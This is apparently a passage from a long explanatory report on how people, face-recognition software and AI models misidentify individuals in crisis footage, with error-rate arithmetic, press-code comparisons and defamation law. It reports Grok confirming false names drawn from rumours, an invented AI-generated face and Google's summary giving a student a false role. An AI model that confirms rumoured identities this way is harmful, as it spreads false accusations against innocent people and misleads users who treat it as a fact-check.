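No naming error by Grok or any other assistant from July to early December 2026 seems to have attracted coverage on the scale of the Nowak case. The assistants may have improved, but it may equally be that no comparable video led people to search for someone's name, or that the mistakes happened in private conversations. The dinner photograph at least suggests that Grok was still confirming false material three months after it had in effect apologised to Hill.

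Public replies can also spread an error further, however much they add to the number of errors. A wrong answer in a private chat may reach only the person who asked, but on X the answer is a public post about the named person. It appears under the claim it seems to confirm, and other people can find it by searching.

### How a rumour becomes its own proof

These features combine into a feedback loop. Somebody posts a guess with a photograph, and others copy it. A more careful reader asks Grok whether the guess is right. Grok searches, finds the copies and gives the name. Anyone who sees the answer can then cite Grok as a second source, and the next search can find those posts too, even though no new evidence has come in at any stage.

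A confirmation from Grok can greatly increase a reader's confidence in a rumoured name. Suppose a reader thinks the rumour has a 30% chance of being right, or odds of 3 to 7, and believes Grok is four times as likely to confirm a true name as a false one. When Grok confirms the name, the odds rise to 12 to 7, or about 63%. If a friend then posts a second confirmation from Grok and the reader treats it as another check, the odds rise to 48 to 7, or about 87%.

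The arithmetic is correct, but the belief about Grok may be wrong. If Grok is only repeating the most common name on X, it will confirm a popular false name as readily as a true one. Its "yes" is then not evidence, and the reader should still put the probability at 30%. Even a careful reader could end up this far off. Fact-checkers advise checking a claim before sharing it, but that fails here because the check relies on the rumour itself.

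In Boston, the police scanner served as a second source for the rumour about Sunil Tripathi, but only after somebody made a false claim about what the police had said. Any user can get a second source from an assistant by asking, usually within three minutes.

The Nowak case shows most of this loop. The false posts came first, Grok's answer referred to "public reports and identifications", and people were relying on Grok to check facts. The reporting does not establish that any of Grok's answers drew on an earlier one, but nothing obvious would prevent this unless the company filters out Grok's replies, which are posted on the same platform it searches.

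Corrections can spread in the same way. By the end of that week, a search for Hill's name would have turned up her statement, the federation's denial and extensive national news coverage, and Grok has since changed its answer. This depended heavily on Hill, who had to publicly link her own name and face to the story to dissociate herself from it. Her former colleague does not seem to have spoken publicly, so his defence online depends on what others have published.

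Even a good correction has a drawback for the person it clears, because it puts their name and the killing on the same page again. An assistant that mixes up names and roles, as Google's summary did with the student in Utah, could then present the denial as an accusation.

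## How reliable is an identification made from footage?

The accusations against Sunil Tripathi in Boston and Mustapha Kharbouch at Brown began when people decided that a stranger in the footage looked like someone in another picture. Experiments show that people are much worse at identifying strangers this way than friends and relatives. Most people still trust their judgment about strangers because they easily recognise people they know, even in bad photographs.

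### How well people match strangers

*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of thirty officers at the Sydney passport office, who compare faces with photographs for a living. Students walked up to the officers' desks with numbered cards. The officer typed in the number, saw a photograph on a laptop and had ten seconds to decide whether it showed the student.

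The test was easier than real passport work. The genuine photographs were only a few days old, and the experimenters chose each false one from a small, varied group of students, so close lookalikes were unlikely. The passport officers still accepted 14% of the false photographs and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. At that rate, an officer who compared one man with 20 strangers who looked about as much like him as the false photographs did in the test would wrongly accept about three of them.

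In a later test, officers and students compared pairs of photographs with no time limit. The two groups did about equally well, although the officers took much longer. They correctly judged 71% of the pairs that showed the same person and 89% of the pairs that showed two different people. Experience didn't help in either test, perhaps because officers seldom find out when they have made a mistake. Individual scores ranged from below 70% to perfect, on tasks where guessing would get 50%.

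According to *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, people matching faces make errors up to 20% of the time even with high-quality frontal pictures, and more often when the pictures are degraded or were taken months apart. Anyone who compares a still from a street video with an old profile photograph is likely to face both problems.

People are extremely accurate at recognizing faces they know well, so an identification from a user who says "that's my brother" deserves more weight than one based on a similar face on a staff page. Slight acquaintance may not be enough for a reliable identification, since a former classmate was among those who thought Tripathi resembled the Boston suspect.

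People do worse when software picks the candidates. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* describes an experiment in which people checked lists of similar faces that commercial software had drawn from real passport photographs. Untrained participants made mistakes on more than half of the lists. Passport officers who checked about 60 such lists a day did no better. People probably do worse with candidates picked by software because the wrong ones are much closer lookalikes. White's team had only a few dozen students to choose from, whereas software can search a whole passport database for the most similar faces.

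### What the best software can do

Face recognition software converts each face into a set of numbers, called a template, and scores how similar two templates are. The operator sets a threshold, and any pair that scores above it counts as a match. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software from many companies on searches that compare one face with a large gallery of stored ones.

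The best face recognition programs are now very good at matching photographs taken years apart. *Face Recognition*, a talk by the NIST scientist Grother (2026), describes a search for the speaker's own 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people. Ten algorithms ranked the portrait first, with a high score, when given photographs taken as late as 2021, including one with the head turned 90 degrees. A few other photographs produced a weak match or did not bring up the portrait among the first 50 candidates. The age of the software matters too. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, which newer ones matched strongly.

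A demonstration with one man's photographs doesn't measure how often facial recognition errs, but NIST's large tests also found very low error rates. In 2024, software from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score* explains that NIST compares miss rates at a strict threshold, where only three searches in 1,000 produce a false match.

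Grother said that a face search "will succeed 100% of the time" under certain conditions. The software must be recent and among the best, the database must contain a photograph of the right person that is not too old, and the search image must be unmanipulated and reasonably good. Crisis footage often fails the image condition, and the person searching usually can't tell whether the right person is in the database.

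A user can't assume that face recognition software will return either the right name or no name from a poor still, because poor images can cause false matches as well as missed ones. Grother showed that a face image of 32 by 24 pixels can score highly against a picture of somebody else. This is probably because such a small image contains so little detail of the individual face that the template the software makes from it mostly reflects the blur. Turning the head away from the camera also increases both missed and false matches.

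Masks hide part of what the software compares, and the gunman's mask at Brown hindered face recognition. Masks can also make false matches more likely, at least for some people. Apple says the chance that a random stranger could unlock a phone with Face ID is about one in a million, but that it is higher for twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13, and higher still if they use Face ID with a mask on.

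The risk of a false match also depends on where people come from. Grother presented false match rates for men aged 20 to 35, measured with one algorithm at one fixed threshold. Pairs of different men born in Poland matched about once in 24,000 comparisons, and pairs born in Ghana about once in 1,550. At that threshold, a search for a Ghanaian man in a gallery of Ghanaian men would return about 15 times as many false matches as the equivalent search among Polish men. Polish and Ghanaian men almost never matched each other. False matches therefore tend to be people who share the suspect's background, which also makes the errors harder for a human checker to spot.

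### Searching ten million faces

A false match rate of one in a million is low enough for unlocking a phone, which compares a face only with the owner's. But searching a gallery of 10 million faces takes 10 million comparisons, and about ten of them will be false matches.

Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that the right person is in the gallery, and a 0.9 probability that the software finds them if they are. The expected number of true matches is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, compared with ten false ones. A match picked at random would be correct about 4% of the time (0.45 ÷ 10.45).

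A match is strong evidence, because the software is 900,000 times as likely to match the right person as a random stranger. But before the search, each face in the gallery had only a 1 in 20 million chance of being the right one, so a matched face is still unlikely to be the right person's.

Ranking the matches by score helps a great deal, because the right face usually scores higher than the lookalikes. But the top match can be right in at most 45% of searches, because in the other 55% the right person is either absent from the gallery or missed by the software. In those searches, the top match is an innocent person whose face the software scored as more similar to the one in the footage than any other in a gallery of millions.

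Face recognition scores do not always distinguish a correct match from a false one, although a high score should make the top match more credible. In 2019, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* found that for at least 5% of images, the correct face ranked first with a score no different from that of a false match.

A stricter threshold can change the result completely, as the last row shows:

| Which match the user takes | Chance that it is right |
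|---|---|
| Any match, with ten false ones expected | 4% |
| The top match, if the right face always outranks the others | 45% |
| Any match, at a threshold where 3 searches in 1,000 give a false one | 99% |

The last row assumes that the software still finds the right person 90% of the time at the stricter setting. The leading programs do better than this with posed photographs, but may not with a small, blurred face, which can also raise the false match rate. Grother lists several face-search websites, including PimEyes. Someone who uses one on a still from a riot is unlikely to know which row of the table applies.

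### Can a general assistant compare two faces?

In the invented station case, an assistant could find the roofing firm's website and compare the man in the green jacket with photographs of its four employees. If the still were clear, good specialist software would make this a strong check, because four comparisons with a false-match rate of one in a million would almost never produce a false match. General-purpose models are much less accurate.

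In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) tested multimodal models on six standard sets of face photographs and found that they lag behind specialised software when the task demands high precision. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports equal error rates for several openly available models. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a model is as likely to accept a pair of photographs of different people as to reject a pair of the same person. Guessing would give 50%. Valley2 had a rate of 16%, and two other models were above 30%. The researchers excluded another model because it gave only two different scores across all the pairs.

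If none of the four roofers was the man in the video, an assistant with Valley2's 16% error rate would have about a 50% chance (1 − 0.84⁴) of wrongly accepting at least one of them. The frame from the invented video might well also be of worse quality than the test photographs.

All the models did worse on a second dataset, where some that had been competitive on the first had error rates of about 35%. The paper attributes the difference to the number of pictures per person. The first dataset often has several, and the researchers averaged their scores. An assistant that sees only a single image can't average scores this way.

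These models are small by current standards, and the results may not apply to the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. But until a company publishes its own assistant's error rates on this kind of footage, the assistant's claim that two faces match deserves little weight.

### Why enhancement does not help

Enlarging a blurred face or "enhancing" it with software cannot recover detail that the camera did not record. A pixel stores roughly the average brightness and colour of a small patch of the scene. For example, a patch containing a dark scar on light skin might have brightness values of 10, 90, 90 and 90, which average 70. A patch of unmarked skin with four values of 70 has the same average, so the camera stores the same number for both. Software cannot determine from that pixel whether the person has a scar.

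Enlarging a face from 32 by 24 pixels to 640 by 480 turns 768 pixels into 307,200, so the software must produce 400 pixels for every one in the original. Simple methods blend neighbouring pixels, which gives a bigger blurred face. AI enhancers add eyelashes, skin texture and a firm jawline. This detail is as invented as the lower face that Grok generated in the Minneapolis case, even though the result looks like a better photograph of the same person.

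Some processing is legitimate. Brightening a dark frame can reveal detail that the camera recorded. Several frames of a face also contain more information than one, because each captures the moving head slightly differently. A user with a blurred still would therefore do better to look for another frame, or a video from another angle, than to sharpen the one they have.

### What a thousand posts are worth

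Resemblance is weak evidence, and repetition adds little to it, as the odds arithmetic from the Grok example shows. If there is a 1% chance that a certain man is the one in the footage before anyone points out a resemblance, the odds are 1 to 99. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if he is the right man divided by its probability if he is not.

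The officers in the Sydney experiment accepted 94% of genuine photographs and 14% of false ones, so a "yes" from them had a likelihood ratio of 94 ÷ 14, or 6.7. The later test with pairs of photographs gives almost the same figure. For a stranger judging likeness from a worse image, a ratio of 5 seems generous enough.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One source | 5 to 99 | 4.8% |
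| Two independent sources | 25 to 99 | 20% |
| One source and a thousand copies of it | 5 to 99 | 4.8% |

People would have been just as likely to copy the post if it were wrong, so the copies don't change the odds that it is right.

Even independent judgments of likeness raise the probability of a correct identification slowly. Four would bring it to 86%, and it would take a fifth to pass 90%. The judgments are also seldom fully independent, because two people who have never read each other's posts may still have been misled by the same shadow in the same frame.

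A single piece of a different kind of evidence can raise the odds much more. Suppose a car rental record, like the one that gave police a name in the Brown case, is a thousand times as likely to turn up for the right man as for a wrong one. It would raise the odds from 1:99 to 1,000:99, a probability of 91%. Its errors would also have different causes, such as a borrowed driving licence, so combining it with a likeness is worth far more than adding another likeness. An assistant that reads thirty-one posts therefore needs to find out how each author knows the name.

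### A "93% match" in Florida

Police have made the same mistakes with better tools than most users have. In September 2026, the Florida Trib, a news site, published an investigation into the arrest of a 38-year-old father in Jacksonville. Prosecutors had charged him with soliciting a child online, which he had not done. *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) reports that the deputy in charge relied on face recognition instead of investigating fully. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports that the case cost him $45,000 and that a court separated him from his daughter. A judge later ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but a police report that should have been erased remained.

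A lawsuit over an earlier investigation nearby shows in more detail how such a case can develop. The plaintiff, Robert Dillon, makes the following allegations in his *First Amended Complaint* (2026), and the court has yet to rule on them. In November 2023 a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. A police officer used a phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a search and reported that Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, was "a 93% match on facial features".

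The investigating officer seems to have taken this to mean that Dillon was almost certainly the man. But a similarity score measures how close two templates are, on a scale that varies between programs. It is not a probability, and it does not reflect how many faces the software searched. One database open to the sheriff's office held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of that size would produce about 38 false matches.

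Two months after the incident, police showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who knew the suspect as a regular customer. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100%" sure. The *First Amended Complaint* argues that her choice mostly repeated the software's match, so it did little to show whether that match was right. The software had picked Dillon because he resembled the man in the footage, and police had then chosen the other five photographs because they resembled Dillon. Even if he was innocent, he was likely to be the closest match to the man she remembered.

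Other evidence suggested that Dillon was the wrong man. Licence plate readers had recorded neither of his vehicles in the county around the day of the incident, and he lived 300 miles away, so he was unlikely to be a regular there. He had also told the officer on the phone that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to the complaint, the officer left all of this out of the arrest warrant application. A sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon at home in August 2024, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

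The sheriff's office was also involved in a third case. In Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*, Jalil Richardson describes spending nearly three months in jail over a car theft he did not commit.

Dillon's lawyers count 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed an incorrect face recognition result. In more than half of them, a witness also picked the wrong person from a photo lineup after the software's mistake. The real total is probably higher, because a case becomes known only if someone discovers the error and makes it public. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many searches police run and how many of the resulting arrests were right. According to the complaint, Detroit and Indiana now forbid police to arrest someone based only on a face recognition result and a photo lineup. Officers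 there need at least one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on the person looking like the suspect.

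## If the name is right, should it be given?

While people on X were sharing an AI-generated face with the wrong name attached, reporters at a Minneapolis newspaper correctly identified the man who shot Renee Good. The US government told them to delete his name. It never claimed that they had named the wrong man, so better evidence could not have settled the dispute.

### How reporters named the Minneapolis agent

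The agent wore a mask, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), did not name him. But hours after the shooting on 7 January 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said that a vehicle had dragged him in an earlier incident. At about the same time, a Minnesota Star Tribune reporter received a tip naming the agent, according to the newspaper's account in *A Fatal Encounter* (Online Journalism Awards).

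The reporters looked for a federal prosecution that matched Noem's remark and found the case of a man in Bloomington, a Minneapolis suburb, who had driven off in June 2025 with an officer's arm caught in his car. Sawyer, Mannix and Nelson explain in *Star Tribune identifies ICE agent who fatally shot woman in Minneapolis* that the indictment omitted the officer's name, but the witness list, jury instructions and hospital photographs identified him as Jonathan Ross. On 8 January DHS confirmed that the agent who killed Good was the officer in the Bloomington case. A law enforcement source also told the newspaper that the agent was Ross, and the newspaper published his name that day.

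If DHS and the court records were both right, the name was right too. That inference fell just short of official confirmation, because no authority had itself connected the name with the shooting.

The Intercept (2026) also named Ross and cited court documents, as did an Associated Press story published by WBUR, *Court records unpack background of Jonathan Ross* (2026). The Star Tribune later described itself as "among the few" to have confirmed the identity independently, so fewer outlets had checked the name than had used it.

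DHS assistant secretary Tricia McLaughlin told Tuquero (2026, *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*), "We are not going to expose the name of this officer." She told the Associated Press that confirming the name would endanger him and his family, and called the Star Tribune's behaviour reckless.

The danger should be taken seriously, but the department had undermined its own position. Noem and Vice President JD Vance cited the dragging to defend the agent, and Gigafact's *Did Kristi Noem’s comments after an ICE agent killed a Minneapolis woman* (2026) concludes that Noem's comments helped reporters identify him. An assistant can make the same mistake if it withholds a name but mentions "the officer dragged in Bloomington last June", because anyone can then find the name by searching.

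On the other side, Minnesota normally releases the names of state and local officers involved in shootings, unless they work undercover. The Star Tribune therefore treated a federal agent much as the state treats its own police. McBride (2026), who writes on journalism ethics for Poynter, told newsrooms covering the shooting to expect accusations of irresponsibility and to stand their ground, because their work was about "holding the powerful accountable".

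How much publishing a name adds to accountability depends on who already knows it. In Southampton, the police watchdog was already investigating the officers who had handcuffed Henry Nowak, so the inquiry did not need the public to know their names. In Minneapolis, state authorities wanted to investigate and accused federal authorities of blocking them. After two federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in the same city on 24 January, the governor's office said it had not received their names. ProPublica found the names in government records and published them, arguing that knowing an officer's identity is one of the main ways the public can hold that officer to account.

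DHS again objected that publicity put officers and their families at risk, and cited an 8,000% increase in death threats, according to FOX 9's *Alex Pretti shooting*. That percentage depends heavily on the starting number, since a rise from one threat to 81 is also 8,000%. Naming someone doesn't guarantee accountability either. Nine months after the shooting, Pretti's father said the US attorney had "stonewalled" the family, according to MPR News' *The fatal shooting of Alex Pretti*.

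### Reasons that apply to private persons

Someone who holds no public office may still need to be named because they are dangerous. If police have named an armed man on the run, an assistant that won't repeat the name leaves his neighbours worse informed. Naming a suspect can also bring more victims forward. Press Gazette's *College of Policing says forces should name suspects when charged* (2013) reports this argument from high-profile sexual assault cases in Britain. Both benefits depend on the name reaching people who can act on it, and police are usually better placed than an assistant to reach them.

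Even for missing people, the *German Press Code* (Deutscher Presserat, 2017) allows newspapers to publish names only in agreement with the authorities. The Presserat, Germany's press council, reprimanded the Passauer Neue Presse for giving the name and job of a missing journalist during a police search. The rule is stricter than many families would want, but a missing person may be hiding from someone, and their name stays in online search results after they come home. An assistant can repeat an appeal by the police or family, with the number to call, after checking that the appeal is still open.

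Crediting a rescuer can usually wait. A day's delay does very little harm to Ahmed al Ahmed, who disarmed one of the Bondi gunmen, and it gives any rescuer time to decide whether to come forward.

A correct name can also clear other people. In Minneapolis, it gave the two men whom strangers had wrongly accused stronger evidence of their innocence than their own denials. But an assistant can often help the wrongly accused without naming anyone else, by repeating a public denial such as Christi Hill's.

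### What a name adds to a face

In the invented station case, millions of people have watched a woman shout at the attacker from the steps without knowing who she is, and her next employer won't find the clip by searching for her name. Once a web page names her as the woman in the clip, viewers can identify her, and anyone who searches for her name can find the clip. When she went out that day, she accepted that passers-by would see her, which is a much smaller thing to accept than being findable by name for years. Under the *Code of Ethics* of the US Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), reporters should consider the "extended reach and permanence" of what they publish.

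Naming a suspect conflicts with the presumption of innocence, because a police inquiry may end quietly while the stories about it stay online. In 2014 the BBC reported a police search of the singer Cliff Richard's home, but prosecutors never charged him. He won a privacy case against the BBC, which then paid him around £2 million towards his legal costs and financial losses, according to Oxford University Press. Under its *Editorial Guidelines*, the Swiss public broadcaster SRG SSR leaves both suspects and victims unnamed as a matter of principle, partly because relatives suffer too.

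The strongest reason for delay is that relatives may not yet know about the death. The Star Tribune received a tip with Renee Good's name a few hours after she died and checked it with her family. When a reporter reached her mother, law enforcement had only just told her that her daughter was dead. If the reporter had called a little earlier, Good's mother might have learned of the death from a newspaper. An assistant that took Good's name from an early post could have broken the news to a cousin, and nobody at the company that runs the assistant would have known.

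### What newsroom codes ask of journalists

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, sets privacy rules in *Section eight* (2021) that the BBC and other UK broadcasters must follow. The press codes in Germany and the US address similar issues. Bellingcat, which investigates events using public images and records, sets its own rules in *Editorial Standards & Practices*.

| | Ofcom (covers the BBC) | SPJ (US) | Deutscher Presserat (Germany) | Bellingcat |
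|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects before charge | Any intrusion on privacy must be "warranted" | Consider the implications before naming | Name only if the public interest outweighs the suspect's | Accuse only on sound evidence, and seek a reply |
| Victims | Take care not to name the dead or injured until next of kin know, unless warranted | Weigh the consequences; take extra care over sex crimes | Name only with consent, or if the victim is a public figure | Consider the effect on survivors and relatives |
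| Children | Under 16, get consent for an intrusion, with exceptions | Use heightened sensitivity | Under 18, as a rule do not identify in crime or accident reports | No separate rule; consider vulnerable groups |
| People filmed by chance | They keep a right to privacy, unless intrusion is warranted | Private people have more control over their information than public figures | Generally do not name witnesses or uninvolved third parties | Show concern for anyone identifiable, especially if they did not post the footage |

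The codes differ most on suspects. An American editor can consider the implications and still name someone the police have only arrested. Under the German code, editors must weigh the strength of the suspicion, the seriousness of the offence and how well known the person already was. The code generally presumes a public interest in naming a suspect when a serious crime took place in public or investigators have applied for an arrest warrant. Crisis footage often shows serious crimes in public, so this presumption will often apply to suspects in it, but the code is much stricter about naming anyone else who appears.

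In Britain, suspects are usually not named until they are charged. The College of Policing, which sets standards for police in England and Wales, told forces in 2013 to name people when they charged them, but not on arrest unless circumstances were exceptional. The Supreme Court's 2022 decision in Bloomberg v ZXC supports a similar rule in privacy law. Current College guidance lets senior officers release additional information on arrest and has them record their reasons. It mentions misinformation that raises community tension, which was the problem in Southport.

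In March 2026, the German press council applied these rules to a viral video from the island of Sylt. The video showed guests on a crowded bar terrace singing xenophobic lyrics. One man also gave a Hitler salute, for which a court later convicted him. In Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Sylt-Video, KI-Bericht und Schleichwerbung* (2026), the council reprimanded Bild.de for making other guests identifiable too, when only the convicted man's conduct justified it. The council had waited for the courts, so its ruling came almost two years after the video and was little help to guests whom strangers had already recognised.

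Holding a public job doesn't always justify naming someone either. The council reprimanded the Berliner Zeitung for naming a caseworker in a story about a woman who became homeless after a dispute with a welfare office. Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Verstöße gegen Persönlichkeitsschutz* (2026) explains that the caseworker held no prominent position and that her conduct was really the authority's. A useful test for footage of officials is whether the conduct was the person's own or the institution's. It is easy to write "the office" instead of naming a clerk who applies its policy, but much harder to do the same for an agent who fires a gun, because the public question is whether that person's decision was lawful.

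The German code also requires any anonymity to be effective. The council criticised TAG24 for a story that shortened two teenage suspects' surnames but gave their first names, ages, nationality and small home town.

### Does any of this transfer to an assistant?

An assistant is likely to treat similar questions alike, so deciding whether to name the woman on the steps to one user is close to deciding for everyone who asks. If one curious person learns who she is, probably nothing happens. But suppose a million people ask, and one in 10,000 of them would threaten her. That is a hundred people, and the assistant can't tell which ones they are. Naming her to everyone who asks is therefore like printing her name in a newspaper, whose readers may also include a hundred such people, even though each answer feels more like a private remark.

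In other respects, an assistant has a weaker case than a newspaper for giving a name. The Berliner Zeitung could go back and shorten the caseworker's name on its website, but an assistant cannot go back and revise its answers in many private conversations. Once an assistant has named the woman, the user can also ask it where she works and which street she lives on, which a reader cannot ask a newspaper story. Ofcom and the German code both protect home addresses separately, so an assistant that has good reason to give a name still needs another reason to give any further details.

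The assistant also can't make some of the checks that the codes assume. Bellingcat tries to give people it accuses a chance to reply, and its *Principles for Data Collection* (2020) asks whether researchers can notify people before publication. With web search, an assistant might have followed the Minneapolis court records, but it could not have called the newspaper's law enforcement source or Good's mother. Even an assistant that could send email would rarely get a reply in the few seconds before it answers.

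Someone named by Bild.de can complain to the German Press Council, which will examine the editors' decision. *Redaktionen auch für KI-generierte Inhalte ethisch verantwortlich* (Deutscher Presserat, 2024) explains that the council added a sentence to its code that year making publications responsible for AI-generated material as well. The code applies only to publishers that have accepted it, not to an AI company that never signed up, and no named editor decides what that company's assistant tells each user.

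According to Bellingcat's *Notes from the Digital Field* (2023), staff take hard cases to an ethics committee, which records each decision as a precedent. An AI company could keep a similar record and make a named person responsible for it.

An assistant can use a newsroom's questions about role, age, consent and public interest, because they concern the person in the picture. A newsroom's permission to be the first to name someone is less suited to an assistant. When the Star Tribune published Ross's name, it told the public something the government was withholding. If an assistant waits for such a report, the user gets the name a few hours later, and the assistant can say who established it and how.

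Waiting for the press to publish a name has a drawback where no newsroom is free to do so. If soldiers shoot a protester in a country that jails reporters, an assistant that relies on the local press will in effect follow the government's wishes. It may have to rely on court records or a careful foreign investigation instead. But naming someone can also do the most damage in those countries. The German code warns that identifying people there can expose them to persecution, and Bellingcat describes the dilemma of a Ukrainian civilian who films a Russian convoy from a flat under occupation. A good case for naming the convoy's commander would not justify naming the person who filmed it.

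### "But the name is already everywhere"

A user whose request is refused may reply that the name is already all over the internet, so repeating it can do no harm. British media regulation gives this argument some support. Oxford University Press' *News-gathering avoiding unjustified intrusion* explains that regulators there may be less likely to find a publication intrusive if similar material was already lawfully in the public domain.

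The German council was stricter in the case of a 25-year-old firefighter who died after a callout. His fire brigade had put his name and photograph on its website, and Bild.de then published the photograph. The council reprimanded Bild.de because the brigade's page did not show that his family had agreed to publication in the press. For private persons, the German reasoning seems better, because a name can be public in one place, for one purpose, without the people concerned having agreed to every other use.

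The claim that a name is "everywhere" is also often an exaggeration, since a user who could already see the name would have less reason to ask for it. Suppose a million people watch the station clip, and the woman's name appears only deep in a few forum threads. To use invented figures, perhaps 1% of viewers would search ten minutes for it, but 20% would ask an assistant a quick question. If the assistant answers, 200,000 people learn her name instead of 10,000. The gap would be far smaller for a name in every headline, because almost anyone curious would already know it.

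Repeating a name that many people have seen can still do harm, because it tells them which name to believe. Before the Star Tribune published, Ross's name and photograph were already circulating online, along with the false name. Someone who wanted to threaten the agent could not be sure which name was right until a trusted source confirmed it. That confirmation made the newspaper's work valuable, but it also meant that DHS's safety argument still had some force even though the name was already online. Once the Associated Press had published the name too, an assistant that repeated it added very little value or risk.

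The argument for naming someone can also weaken with time. Bild.de received another reprimand for naming the real people on whom a murderer in a new thriller was based. Their crimes were decades old, and the council decided that their interest in staying anonymous and returning to ordinary life clearly outweighed the public's interest in knowing who they were. An assistant that can still find an old name therefore has to consider whether the reason for giving it still holds.

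On the evening of 7 January, an assistant had good reason to withhold any name for the agent, including the right one, Ross. Since 8 January, it has been able to give his name, explain that reporters established it from court records, and add that DHS refused to confirm it. Refusing to name him now would be withholding too much, because his name is well established and the case concerns an official's use of deadly force.

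## Who is liable when the name is wrong?

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. Jonathan Ross had little basis for a claim, because reporters had named the right man. The two men whom strangers mistook for him had a stronger case. The obvious people to sue were those who posted the accusation, but such people are often anonymous and seldom have much money. The company behind an AI assistant is easier to find and can afford to pay damages. Courts have only begun to decide when such a company is liable.

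### What "Yes, that is him" amounts to

In the invented station case, suppose a user names one of the firm's four roofers and asks whether he is the attacker in the green jacket. The assistant answers, "Yes, that is [name]," but the roofer was at home that evening. To win in an American court, he would have to prove that the assistant made a false and damaging statement of fact about him, that it reached someone other than him, that the company was at fault and that he suffered harm.

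If a user asks whether a named person did something wrong and the assistant answers "yes", that answer is a statement of fact even though the user supplied the name, because it affirms the accusation. Hedging doesn't necessarily change this. In Milkovich v. Lorain Journal (1990), the US Supreme Court held that putting "in my opinion" in front of an accusation does not protect it if the accusation implies something that can be proved false.

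The roofer's reputation suffers because the name comes with an accusation. If the user had asked about the man on the ground, the same mistake would have labeled the roofer a victim. That could terrify his family but would not normally make anyone think worse of him. Defamation law therefore does little for people misidentified as victims or rescuers. It can cover someone who is correctly named but given a false role, such as the Utah student whom Google's summary described as the FBI's person of interest.

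A company can be liable for a wrong name even if its assistant gave it to only one user. OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT does not publish in the legal sense because it is only "a private drafting tool" for the user, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024). The Georgia court let that case continue anyway. A small audience usually means small damages, but the user can enlarge that audience by posting a screenshot.

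How much fault the roofer must prove depends on whether he is a public figure or a private person. Public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974) concerned Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer whom a magazine had falsely portrayed as a communist after he represented the family of a young man a policeman had killed. The Supreme Court held that states could let private persons win by proving less than actual malice, as long as the states required some fault. Most states chose negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

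The Court's two reasons were that private persons have not sought public attention and have less chance of getting a reply heard. Both fit people in crisis footage well. A private person who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury, including humiliation and mental anguish. On matters of public concern, they must prove actual malice to win punitive damages or damages that a jury presumes without proof of injury.

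### Repeating a name is publishing it

If an assistant took the roofer's name from thirty-one posts, pointing to those posts would not be a defense. Under an old common law rule, someone who repeats a libel is liable as if they had made it, even if they cite their source.

Australia's Seven Network made roughly the same mistake that Grok later made with Christi Hill. On 13 April 2024, a man stabbed six people to death at a shopping centre in Bondi Junction, Sydney. Users on X named a 20-year-old student as the attacker, and Seven repeated the name on air the next morning. The real attacker was a 40-year-old man. Seven apologised, settled the student's claim within weeks on confidential terms and told him in writing that the identification was "a grave mistake". A settlement sets no precedent, but this one suggests Seven thought it was unlikely to succeed by arguing that X users had named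 the student first.

The New York Post's "Bag Men" cover showed two men from the Boston Marathon crowd without naming them, but their faces were enough to identify them. The Post wrote on the cover that federal agents were seeking the pair, and investigators had in fact circulated their pictures. In the accompanying text, it also said there was no direct evidence linking them to the bombing. In 2014 a Massachusetts judge nevertheless allowed their libel claims to proceed, because a reader could take the cover to mean that they were the bombers. The parties settled later that year for an undisclosed sum.

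The main exception to the repetition rule is a privilege for reporting official records and statements. Most American states protect a fair and accurate account of a court record or an official statement, even when the official was wrong. If the police name the roofer at a press conference, an assistant can usually report that safely. An officer's private tip to a journalist often falls outside the privilege, as does a supposed official statement that no official made, such as the scanner call that supposedly named Sunil Tripathi.

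Richard Jewell's case shows that a newspaper can avoid liability for naming an innocent man as a suspect if investigators did suspect him. Jewell was a security guard at the 1996 Atlanta Olympics who found a suspicious bag and helped move people away before the bomb in it exploded. Three days later the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the FBI suspected him. Prosecutors cleared him that October, and another man later pleaded guilty. NBC and CNN settled with Jewell, but the Atlanta newspaper fought for more than a decade and won. A Georgia appeals court ruled in 2001 that Jewell had become a public figure in the matter, partly because of the interviews he gave when people thought he was a hero. In 2011, after his death, the same court held that the articles were substantially true when they appeared, because investigators did suspect him. Georgia's Supreme Court declined to hear his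 estate's appeal.

An assistant could therefore repeat "the FBI suspects him" about an innocent man and have a good defence, even though the man would suffer much as Jewell did. Under the ruling on Jewell's interviews, a rescuer who thanks well-wishers on television may also have to prove actual malice if they later sue over a false accusation.

### England and Australia

The roofer would face a different set of obstacles outside the United States.

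| | US, private person | England and Wales | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proves whether the statement is true | Usually the claimant | The defendant | The defendant |
| Must the claimant prove fault? | Yes, usually negligence | No | No |
| Minimum harm | Actual injury, unless there was actual malice | Serious harm to reputation | Serious harm, in most states |
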